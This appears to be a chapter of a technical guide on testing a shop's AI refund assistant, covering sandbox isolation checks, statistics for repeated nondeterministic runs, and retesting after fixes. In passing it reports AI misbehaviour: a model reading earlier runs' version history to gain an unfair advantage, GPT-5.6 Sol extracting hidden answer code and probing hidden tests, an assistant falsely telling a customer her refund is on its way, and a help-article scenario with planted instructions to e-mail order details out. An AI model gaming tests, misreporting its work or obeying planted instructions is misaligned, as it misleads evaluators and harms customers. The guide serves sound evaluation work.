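| Change a specially created record in the live order database | Refusal | The record in the live database |
| Send an e-mail to an outside address that the shop owns | No delivery | The inbox at that address |
| Open a web page on a server that the shop owns | No connection | The server's log |
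| Look up an outside domain name | No answer | The log of the shop's own name server |
| Connect to the dummy payment service | Success | The dummy's records |

The last attempt should succeed, because if the script is broken or the network is down, every connection will fail and the environment will look isolated even if it isn't. The script should use only targets that the shop owns and never send a real payment, so that a failed barrier doesn't cause the harm it was supposed to prevent.

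The third column matters because an error message inside the environment doesn't prove that nothing left it. For example, an e-mail program may report a timeout after the message has gone. The script should run before every session, because someone may have changed a network setting or copied a live password into the test configuration since the last one. If any result is wrong, the session should not start.

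## Repeating tests whose results vary

The testers can check the permission rule at $100.01 with one constructed call, but they have to run a torn-jacket conversation many times and then work out what they can conclude from the results.

### Where the variation comes from

The best-known source of variation is sampling. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different word early in a reply can change everything after it, including whether the model looks up the order before it requests a refund.

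At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should always get the same reply. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that replies from commercial services still vary at this setting. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical up to about the 103rd token, so a tester who compared only short answers might have seen no variation.

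The replies vary because computers round most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the last digit of the sum. In many programming languages, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds up numbers inside the model. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that replies vary mainly because the load on the server, and therefore the batch size, changes from one request to the next. When the company rewrote the low-level code to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. A shop that rents its model from a provider can't make that change itself.

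*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's output. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain of thought.

Other variation comes from outside the model. Tools return different results on different days. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, a test order delivered on 1 September stops qualifying on 2 October, and a scenario that expects a refund will then fail even though the assistant is right to refuse. Anthropic notes that tests of conversational agents often need a second language model to play the customer. This simulated customer may give the order number immediately in one run and fail to give it in the next. If another model grades the conversation, its grade can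 change too.

Testers can measure how much the grader adds to the variation in results by having it grade the same saved conversation 20 times. They should remove as much of this variation as they can, because customers don't interact with the grader. Variation in what the simulated customer writes is worth keeping, because real customers' messages vary too.

### When every run passes

Suppose the testers run the torn-jacket scenario 20 times and the assistant passes every time. If its true failure rate were 5%, it would still have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of doing this, so the result hardly counts against a rate of 5%. To find the confidence bound, the testers look for the failure rate p at which 20 clean runs would have only a 5% chance:

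(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

At 95% confidence, then, the assistant might still mishandle one torn jacket in seven. The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives:

| Runs, all passed | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

With about 20 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, so a requirement ten times stricter needs about ten times as many runs. These figures also assume that no run fails. If one does, the testers need 473 runs in total, instead of 299, to show a failure rate below 1%.

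The cost depends heavily on the agent. Bhardwaj uses a price of $0.15 per run in one example and $5 to $15 for complex runs on the most capable models. At those prices, 2,995 runs of a single scenario would cost about $450 in the first case and $15,000 to $45,000 in the second. This is a good reason to put the strictest requirements in ordinary code, which testers can check directly.

### When some runs fail

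With a mixture of passes and failures, testers report an interval for the true pass rate. The formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. After 20 clean runs it gives an interval of exactly 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

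The Clopper–Pearson interval works directly from the probabilities of each possible result, and software has to find its limits. The lower limit is the true pass rate at which a result this good or better would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would have a 2.5% chance. For an assistant that passes 90% of its runs, the two methods give:

| Passes | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
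|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | 78.2% to 96.7% |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | 85.0% to 93.8% |

The Wilson interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but slightly less often for some rates. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider, but contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay uses Wilson for its verdicts and Clopper–Pearson for formal guarantees. The shop could similarly use Wilson for routine tests and Clopper–Pearson where the result affects a contract or could lead to serious harm.

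Testers should also say whether a limit is one-sided. The 13.9% limit for 20 clean runs comes from the one-sided version of Clopper–Pearson, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The two-sided version splits that 5% evenly between the two sides and gives 16.8%.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If the assistant succeeds in 90% of runs, it has a 99.999999% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries but only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding in all eight. Researchers call these two measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of tries:

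pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

Anthropic recommends pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for tools where one success is enough. It recommends pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for agents that have to be consistent. A programmer who asks for eight versions of a function can test them all and keep one that works. A shop whose agent helps eight customers with torn jackets needs pass^k because each customer gets only one conversation.

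Even a rare failure can be enough for an attacker. If a trick works on the assistant 1% of the time and nothing stops people from retrying, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A report that the assistant "resisted 99% of attacks" would be accurate, but an attacker who kept trying would probably still succeed.

Estimating pass^k also magnifies the uncertainty in the pass rate. After 9 passes in 10 runs, the Wilson interval for the pass rate runs from 60% to 98%. Raising both limits to the eighth power puts the chance of eight successes in a row between 2% and 87%. Testers who want to report pass^8 need far more than eight runs.

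An overall pass rate can't replace pass^k either, because pass^k also depends on how failures are spread across scenarios. Suppose one assistant passes 90% of the time in each of ten scenarios, while another always passes nine scenarios and always fails the tenth. Both have an overall pass rate of 90%, but pass^8, averaged over the ten scenarios, is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this point. Developers can repair or block failing tasks only if the same tasks fail from run to run.

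### How consistent current models are

The researchers who sent that comment measured consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their preprint covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the conference version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each model five times on every task and set the temperature to zero where the service allowed it, so that random sampling would not explain the differences between runs.

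The Princeton team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations, and is much closer to the shop's situation. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

For each task, the outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, all successes or all failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. A model that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it. A model that succeeded by coin toss would score 0.20 on average over five runs, rather than 0, because the tosses sometimes land the same way.

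Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. From run to run, they chose similar kinds of actions but took them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. An overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund.

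The study supports its general conclusion better than it supports any claim about a single task. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, but averages over 26 or 165 tasks are much less uncertain. The team used one harness per benchmark, and another harness could produce a different pattern. Readers also found a mistake in the preprint's description of how the team calculated outcome consistency, so those scores should be quoted from the conference version.

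### More scenarios or more runs

A team that can afford 500 runs has to decide how to divide them. If it writes m scenarios and runs each n times, the uncertainty in the average pass rate is:

variance = between-scenario variance ÷ m + within-scenario variance ÷ (m × n)

The between-scenario variance measures how much the true pass rate differs across scenarios. The within-scenario variance measures how much results differ when the team repeats a scenario. The standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root of the total.

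Suppose the two variances are 0.04 and 0.10. That would fit a difficult suite in which the assistant passes about 83% of runs. (At the 98% in the shop's own coverage statement, both would have to be much smaller.) The 500 runs then give:

| Scenarios × runs | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 50 | 0.04/10 + 0.10/500 | 6.5 points |
| 50 × 10 | 0.04/50 + 0.10/500 | 3.2 points |
| 250 × 2 | 0.04/250 + 0.10/500 | 1.9 points |
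| 500 × 1 | 0.04/500 + 0.10/500 | 1.7 points |

Adding scenarios reduces both terms, while adding runs per scenario reduces only the second. With 50 scenarios, the standard error would still be 2.8 points after a million runs of each. Running 500 scenarios once each gives the smallest error in the table, but it can't distinguish constant failures from occasional ones. Running fewer scenarios twice each gives only a slightly larger error and starts to distinguish them.

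The table leaves out the cost of scenarios, which matters if a person has to write and check each one. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per scenario is √[(within-scenario variance ÷ between-scenario variance) × (cost of a scenario ÷ cost of a run)]. If a scenario costs $20 of staff time and a run costs $0.20, the variance ratio of 2.5 gives √(2.5 × 100), or about 16 runs. The shop's choice of 50 scenarios with ten runs each looks sensible on those figures. If software could write good scenarios for $0.20 each, one or two runs per scenario would be enough.

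None of this applies to a single scenario that could do serious harm. Suppose a help article contains hidden instructions to e-mail the customer's order details to an outside address. Neither of the shop's fixed rules would stop this, because the order is the customer's own and no refund is involved. If the assistant obeys in 5% of runs, a suite that runs the scenario twice has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Results from the other 249 scenarios don't help, because handling torn jackets well is no evidence that the assistant will ignore planted instructions. The shop needs 299 clean runs of this scenario before it can claim a failure rate below 1%, and it should report the result separately because averaging it with the others could hide a problem.

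### Accuracy on the test set and beyond it

The variance formula applies when the team wants to generalize from its suite to all similar situations. If the team cares only about the 50 scenarios it wrote, the differences between them add no uncertainty, because it has tested them all. The between-scenario term drops out, and the standard error for 500 runs falls from 3.2 points to 1.4.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, names these two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions like them. The paper argues that evaluators often report one number without saying which of the two it estimates.

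Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the choice of measure can change a conclusion. In these cases, one model really did better on the benchmark's questions, but there are too few questions to show that it would do better on others. A common shortcut estimates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. NIST adds that more runs per question can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy.

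Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which are standard in other fields, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

Repeating each question can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, their success varied more between questions and less between runs than on the logic questions. A team with results like those for the tables would benefit from finding the hard questions, while extra runs would be more useful on the logic questions.

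Generalized accuracy covers only scenarios similar to those tested. If all 50 of the shop's scenarios are in English web chat, no formula extends the result to e-mail. Even within English web chat, the calculation treats the scenarios as a random sample, but testers who write scenarios by hand tend to choose situations that come to mind easily.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Suppose the shop requires the assistant to pass at least 85% of runs of a difficult scenario, and it passes 45 of 50. That is 90%, which looks like a pass, but the Wilson interval starts at 78.6%. Bhardwaj uses a rule with three verdicts:

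- pass if the whole interval is at or above the required rate;
- fail if the whole interval is below it;
- inconclusive otherwise.

Under this rule, 45 of 50 and 90 of 100 are both inconclusive. A result of 180 of 200 passes narrowly, with an interval that starts at 85.1%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same result starts at 84.98%, which would make it inconclusive, so the shop should choose its interval before it sees any results.

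An inconclusive verdict means there were too few runs to decide whether the system passes. A team under pressure to release a product can honestly report that verdict instead of reporting a pass. When deciding whether to release, the team should still treat the result as "not yet shown" and either plan more runs or hold back the feature.

In AgentAssay, a suite of scenarios fails if any scenario fails, passes if all of them pass, and is inconclusive otherwise. This rule makes false failures likely in large suites. If each of 50 scenarios had a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, an acceptable assistant would have a 92% chance of at least one false failure. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of scenarios grows. The strongest of 50 apparent failures counts only if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that bad from an acceptable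 assistant, is at most 0.05 ÷ 50, or 0.001. The threshold for the next strongest is 0.05 ÷ 49, and so on until one misses its threshold.

### Sequential testing

A fixed plan of 100 runs wastes money if the first ten all fail. In a sequential test, the testers update a score after every run and stop as soon as it reaches one of two limits. AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

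The testers begin with two pass rates, one that they consider good enough and one that they consider too low. Take 90% and 80%. They accept a 5% risk of failing an assistant that passes 90% of the time and a 10% risk of passing one that manages only 80%. The test then works like this:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. A successful run adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.118, because success is a little less likely at the lower rate.
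3. A failed run adds ln(0.20/0.10), or +0.693, because failure is twice as likely at the lower rate.
4. If the score reaches ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, the verdict is a pass.
5. If it reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or +2.89, the verdict is a fail.
6. Otherwise the testers make another run.

An assistant passes after 20 runs with no failures, or after 26 runs with one failure. The test ends after five runs if all five fail.

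A fixed-size test with the same risks needs about 100 runs. Bhardwaj says the sequential test averages 52 runs if the true rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%, but his formulas give about 54 in both cases, which still saves nearly half the runs. The sequential test takes longest when the true rate is between the two, averaging about 80 runs near 85%, and an unlucky sequence can take many more. Testers should set a maximum number of runs in advance and call the result inconclusive if the score hasn't reached a limit by then.

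A pass in this test shows less than a pass under the interval rule. Twenty clean runs are good evidence that the assistant succeeds more than 80% of the time, but they are compatible with a failure rate of 13.9%, so they don't show that it reaches 90%. The Wilson rule would require 35 clean runs to show that. A report that says "passed at 90%" should also state which rule it used.

### AgentAssay's results

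Bhardwaj estimates that testing an expensive agent on 50 scenarios, 100 times each, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check. His own experiments cost $227 in total for 7,605 runs of shopping, customer-support and coding agents on five models. In the main comparison, the sequential test reduced the average check from 100 runs to 22 and its cost from $0.287 to $0.064, a saving of 78%.

The saving was 77.5% to 78.2% across the three kinds of agent, which he presents as remarkably consistent. The figures agree because every agent passed every run, and a sequential test with fixed settings always stops at the same point when nothing fails. The experiment also couldn't show whether the test detects a drop in the pass rate, because there was no drop.

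AgentAssay can also compare "behavioral fingerprints". It turns the record of each run into a list of numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how much it cost, and then tests whether two sets of runs differ. In the main results table, this method detected changes 86% of the time, while comparing passes and failures detected none. Elsewhere the report gives 79% and 80%. All the agents kept passing, so these were changes in how they worked, and a shop may not mind some changes of this kind, such as longer replies from its assistant.

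The largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing recorded runs instead of making new ones. This is useful for checking old conversations against a new rule, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that it can't test a new version of an agent, because no recordings of that version exist yet. The comparison seems to have reused runs elsewhere too. At the average run counts he gives, its 1,250 results would have needed about 40,000 runs, over five times as many as the whole project made. The repetitions were therefore probably not independent, and the results are best read as a demonstration that the software works.

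### When runs are not independent

The formulas in this section assume that each run is an independent sample from the same system. If the first torn-jacket run refunds the order and nobody resets it, the second run tests a request for a second refund. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Shared limits can instead hurt results, since one server running out of memory can make twenty runs fail together.

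When runs come in related groups, a rough correction is:

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

Suppose the testers make 300 runs without a failure, in groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5 because the runs share a server and a simulated customer. The 300 runs then provide about as much evidence as 55 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%.

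Stored replies are an extreme case, because twenty copies of one reply count as one piece of evidence. Bhardwaj deals with this by varying the temperature and random seed between runs. For the shop, a different temperature would be a path difference, so giving each run a new order number and customer name would be better.

### When the grader makes mistakes

More runs don't correct a faulty grader. They produce a narrower interval around the wrong number.

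Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of runs, and the grader catches 80% of those failures but also rejects 2% of good conversations. The reported failure rate will be 0.8% + 1.98%, or about 2.8%, and about seven in ten of the reported failures will be false. Even a perfect assistant would have almost no chance of 299 clean runs with this grader. A lenient grader is more dangerous. If it never rejects a good conversation but misses half of the bad ones, 299 clean runs support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate rather than 1%.

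Mistakes in a test can also reward the wrong behavior. Anthropic describes a benchmark from METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, in which the instructions for some tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required models to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. Anthropic also advises that when a capable model fails a task in every one of many runs, the fault is more likely to be in the task than in the model.

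For the refund assistant, ordinary code can answer most questions about whether money moved by checking the payment records. If the shop needs a model to grade other results, two staff members should read every failure it reports and a random sample of the passes. Busy teams skip the passes, but reading them is the only way to find failures the grader missed.

### Stopping when the result looks good

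An assistant with a true failure rate of 13.9% has a 5% chance of passing 20 runs in a row. Suppose a run fails, someone blames a slow network, and the team starts again from zero. If the team allows itself five attempts, the chance that at least one of them produces 20 straight passes rises to 23%. The team will then report 20 passes out of 20 with 95% confidence, but the confidence level for this procedure is only 77%.

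Adding runs to an inconclusive test has a similar effect. A team that recalculates the Wilson interval after every run and stops as soon as the interval clears the required rate gives the assistant many chances to pass by luck. Unlike an ordinary interval, Wald's limits allow for a check after every run, so a sequential test can stop early without increasing its stated risks. The team should either fix the number of runs beforehand or choose a sequential rule, and in both cases count every run since the last change to the assistant.

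### Discarding runs

Leaving out awkward runs can change a result more than any of these problems. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

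The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. The estimate then depended on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
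|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Leaving the runs out may sound like the neutral choice, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the general trend, and from other scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far beyond its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.)

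The refund assistant could produce a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose that out of 200 runs, 180 pass, 8 fail and 12 time out. The pass rate is 95.7% if the testers drop the timeouts and 90% if they count them as failures. If the timeouts happen mostly on orders with many items, dropping them removes the hardest cases. Timeouts should count as failures, because a customer who waits two minutes and gets no reply has not been helped. The testers can void a run if their own equipment broke for a reason unrelated to the assistant, such as a power cut. They should write down the rule for voiding runs before the first run, then report how many runs it removed and what the pass rate would have been with those runs included.

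## Retesting after a fix or a change

After a failure, somebody usually changes the assistant, so the existing test results apply to a version that customers no longer use. A retest repeats the failed test to check whether the failure is gone. Regression tests repeat the tests that passed to check that what worked before still works.

Suppose the customer with the torn jacket writes again to ask about her $140. The permission check is still holding the refund for approval, but the assistant tells her the money is on its way. Both fixed rules have worked, since no money has left the shop. The fault is in what the model wrote, so it may not appear in the next conversation.

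### The procedure

1. Measure the failure rate before changing anything. The testers run the scenario 50 times on the current version, and the assistant makes the false promise in 10 runs, or 20%. They save the logs and the configuration.
2. Ask someone other than the developer who will make the fix to write new variants of the scenario, and run these on the current version too. A variant that never failed before the fix can't show that the fix worked.
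3. Once the fix is in place, check in the logs that the new version is answering, then repeat the original scenario.
4. Run the variants, which the developer still hasn't seen.
5. Rerun the regression tests for everything the fix touches.
6. If the fix includes a new fixed control, test that control directly.

When the testers repeat the original scenario on the fixed version, they should also run it on the old version the same day. If the false promise has disappeared from the old version too, something other than the fix removed it. For example, the model's host may have updated its software, and the failure could return with the next update.

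A fix can change behavior that its author meant to leave alone. For example, if the developer tells the assistant never to say that a refund is on its way, the assistant may also stop confirming $40 refunds that the shop has paid.

The developer could instead have the harness write the sentence about the refund's status directly from the payment records. The testers can check that code with four constructed cases, in which the refund is paid, held, declined or missing from the records. The model might still contradict the sentence elsewhere in its reply, so the testers also need to repeat the conversations.

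Testers then add the failed scenario and its variants to the regression suite. These tests should fail on the old version at least some of the time, because otherwise they wouldn't have caught the fault. After its March 2026 caching bug, Anthropic checked its code-review tool this way, by giving it the faulty code changes again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. Because this was only one bug, the result is weak evidence of how many others the tool would find.

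### How many clean reruns are enough

The developer will probably try the original scenario two or three times and see it work. If the fix did nothing and the failure rate is still 20%, three clean runs in a row have a 51% chance (0.8³). The testers need 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, and rarer failures need many more:

| Failure rate, if the fix did nothing | Chance of three clean runs | Clean runs needed to bring the chance below 5% |
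|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

Fourteen clean runs are good evidence that the rate has fallen below 20%, but they are still compatible with a rate of 19%. Whatever the rate was before, the testers need 59 clean runs to claim that the assistant now makes the false promise in fewer than 5% of conversations.

The original 20% is also only an estimate. With 10 failures in 50 runs, the Wilson interval is 11% to 33%. If the true rate was 11%, the testers would need 26 clean runs rather than 14 to rule out a useless fix, so planning with the lower limit is safer.

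Some fixes help without removing the failure. Suppose the new version makes the false promise in 4 of 50 runs, compared with 10 of 50 before. The rate seems to have fallen by more than half, but a fix that changed nothing would still have about a 7% chance of producing a result at least this favorable. The shop has firm evidence that the failure still happens, and only weak evidence that the fix made it less frequent.

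Trying one useless fix after another has the same effect as restarting a failed test until it passes. If ten useless fixes get 14 runs each, there is a 36% chance that at least one will appear to work. When a fix passes, testers should therefore test it again with a fresh set of runs and count only those.

### Fixes that fit only the reported wording

Suppose the log shows that the customer wrote, "Have I got my money for the torn jacket yet?" The developer adds an instruction to say that the refund is waiting for approval when a customer asks about money for a torn item. The original scenario then passes 100 times in a row. But the assistant may still make the false promise to someone who asks when the refund for a broken kettle will reach her account. It may also give wrong answers that it didn't give before the change.

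The variants should therefore change one or more details of the situation, and in some of them the correct reply should be different:

| What changes | Variant | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "When will it show up on my card?" | Waiting for approval |
| Item | A $180 kettle that arrived broken | Waiting for approval |
| Channel | The original question, sent by e-mail | Waiting for approval |
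| Language | The original question in the second language | Waiting for approval |
| Timing | The original question, after staff have approved the refund | Paid |
| Amount | A torn $60 shirt, refunded at once | Paid |
| Decision | The original question, after staff have declined the refund | Declined |

The last three rows would catch the new instruction's side effect of making the assistant say "waiting for approval" no matter what the payment records contain.

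Suppose the testers write 20 variants of the original scenario and run each five times. If the fix left the 20% failure rate unchanged in half of the variants, they can expect about 10 failures in the 100 runs. Another 100 runs of the original scenario would probably have shown none.

The developer needs some examples to understand the fault, so the testers can hand over ten variants and withhold the other ten. If the assistant passes the ten the developer saw and fails the hidden ones, the developer has fitted the fix to the examples. Once the developer has read the hidden variants, the testers need new ones for the next attempt.

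Bhardwaj's AgentAssay includes metamorphic tests, which can provide variants with little effort. Testers don't need to know the correct answer to each variant, only how the answers should relate to each other. For example, if two held refunds differ only in the item, the assistant should report the same status for both. Such a test can't detect a mistake that the assistant makes in every variant, so it works best alongside scenarios with known answers.

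### Comparing two versions

Regression tests check whether the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the assistant passes 90% of runs in a difficult part of the suite, and the shop wants to notice if a change lowers this to 80%. The shop accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop (90% power).

If the old rate is known, NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the number of runs as:

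n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old pass rate and p₁ is the lower rate that the shop wants to detect. The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 10% risks. For a drop from 90% to 80%:

n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 101.3

NIST rounds this up to 102 in its example of a factory where defects rise from 10% to 20%. A correction for defects coming in whole numbers raises it to 112. The formula relies on an approximation that needs a reasonably large sample. One NIST criterion is that the sample should be large enough to expect at least five passes and five failures, which means 50 runs at a 10% failure rate and 500 at 1%.

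If the shop has to measure both versions, chance affects both results. With p̄ as the average of the two rates, here 0.85, a standard formula gives:

n = [(1.645√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.282√(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 216.6

That is 217 runs of each version, or 434 in total, more than four times as many as against a known rate. (Bhardwaj uses a slightly different formula, which gives 215 per version.)

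A rate is "known" only if it comes from a fixed requirement or a very long record. Passing 45 of 50 runs of the last release doesn't make the rate known, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. If the shop has 500 runs of the old version on file, about 130 runs of the new one are enough, provided both sets used the same path, scenarios and grader. Smaller drops take more runs to detect, about 640 of each version for a drop from 98% to 95%.

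These formulas apply when every run has the same chance of passing. If a suite mixes easy and hard scenarios, the testers should run both versions on the same ones. Suppose each version runs ten times on each of 50 scenarios, with the variances from the earlier example (0.04 between scenarios and 0.10 within them). If the two versions run on different sets of scenarios, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points. If they run on the same set and the change affects every scenario equally, it is 2 points, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

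Bhardwaj also has a rule for turning such a comparison into a verdict. The new version fails if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the testers have chosen. It passes if the drop isn't significant and there were enough runs for a good chance of detecting one. Any other result is inconclusive. He claims the rule has 90% power when the true drop equals the minimum, but the measured drop then falls short of the minimum about half the time. With a 10-point minimum, the rule therefore misses a real 10-point drop about half the time, even with thousands of runs. Testers can catch such a drop more reliably by setting the minimum lower, at 5 points for example.

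"Not significant" can also mean there were too few runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* compares that model with its predecessor and describes regressions on a test of emotional reliance as "not statistically significant". How reassuring this is depends on how large a regression the test could have detected. With 50 runs per version, a real drop from 90% to 80% would come out as not significant about 60% of the time. As separate evidence, OpenAI reviewed the model's behavior in online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable responses.

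### Which earlier results still count

A deliberate fix is only one reason to test again. The testers should compare the current configuration with the one they recorded and rerun tests for whatever has changed:

| What changed | Earlier results now out of date | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | All conversations | Every conversation scenario, the variants from past findings, and tests of how the harness parses tool calls |
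| System prompt | All conversations | Every conversation scenario, starting with those that the new wording concerns |
| Tool | Direct tests of its code and conversations that use it (all conversations if its description changed) | Constructed calls to the tool, then the affected conversations |
| Permission | Direct tests of the rule and conversations in which it blocks something | Constructed calls at every enforcement point, the end-to-end connection test, then those conversations |
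| Retrieval data | Conversations that draw on the changed articles | Scenarios about those policies, and a check for planted instructions |
| Filter | Tests of what the filter blocks and lets through | Saved replies, both harmful and harmless, sent through the new filter |
| Serving software | Potentially all conversations | A fixed sample from every channel, at busy and quiet times, with some long and resumed conversations |

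A change to what the model reads or how it runs could make all the test conversations out of date, because a sentence about refunds can also change how the assistant looks up orders. The direct tests of the permission check still count if nobody has changed its code or the software it depends on. If the change affects only code that runs after the model, the testers can replay saved model outputs through that code and may need few new conversations.

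Running the refund assistant's 50 scenarios ten times each costs $100 at $0.20 a run, so the shop can rerun all of them after every change to the prompt and would save little by choosing a subset. With an agent that costs $5 to $15 per run, the same suite would cost $2,500 to $7,500. A team testing such an agent could always rerun the scenarios where a failure could do serious harm, add those closest to the change, and sample the rest.

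Help articles change every day, and the model's host may change its servers without notice. The shop can't run the full suite after every change, but it can run a small fixed set of scenarios every night and the full suite weekly.

If the shop reverses a change, the older results apply again only if everything else has stayed the same.

### The August 2025 sampling fix

In December 2024 Anthropic found a fault in the software that runs Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. At temperature zero, the software should have picked the most probable token, but it occasionally dropped that token from the list of candidates. Engineers deployed a workaround.

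The underlying cause was a difference in rounding. Claude's models calculate the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, could convert some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and the top token could be dropped.

In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that corrected the precision problem. The engineers believed they had dealt with the root cause, so they removed the December workaround at the same time. Removing it exposed a deeper fault that it had unintentionally hidden. Approximate top-k, a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens, sometimes returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

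The new fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A retest of the December failure with one model at one batch size could easily have passed.

Anthropic eventually accepted a minor loss of efficiency and switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which took much less compute than it used to.

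Removing a workaround is itself a change, so it is safer to do it separately. The testers can first try the new code with the workaround in place, then remove the workaround and test again with every model and under different loads. If the replies get worse only after the removal, the removal is the likely cause. The shop's instructions may also contain workarounds, such as a sentence someone added after a complaint two years ago. If each one has a note naming the failure it was meant to prevent, the next developer will know what to retest before deleting it.

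### The April 2026 system-prompt change

When Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7, a model that tends to write at length, it added a system prompt line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic found no regressions in the evaluations it ran over several weeks of internal testing, and released the line with the new model on 16 April 2026.

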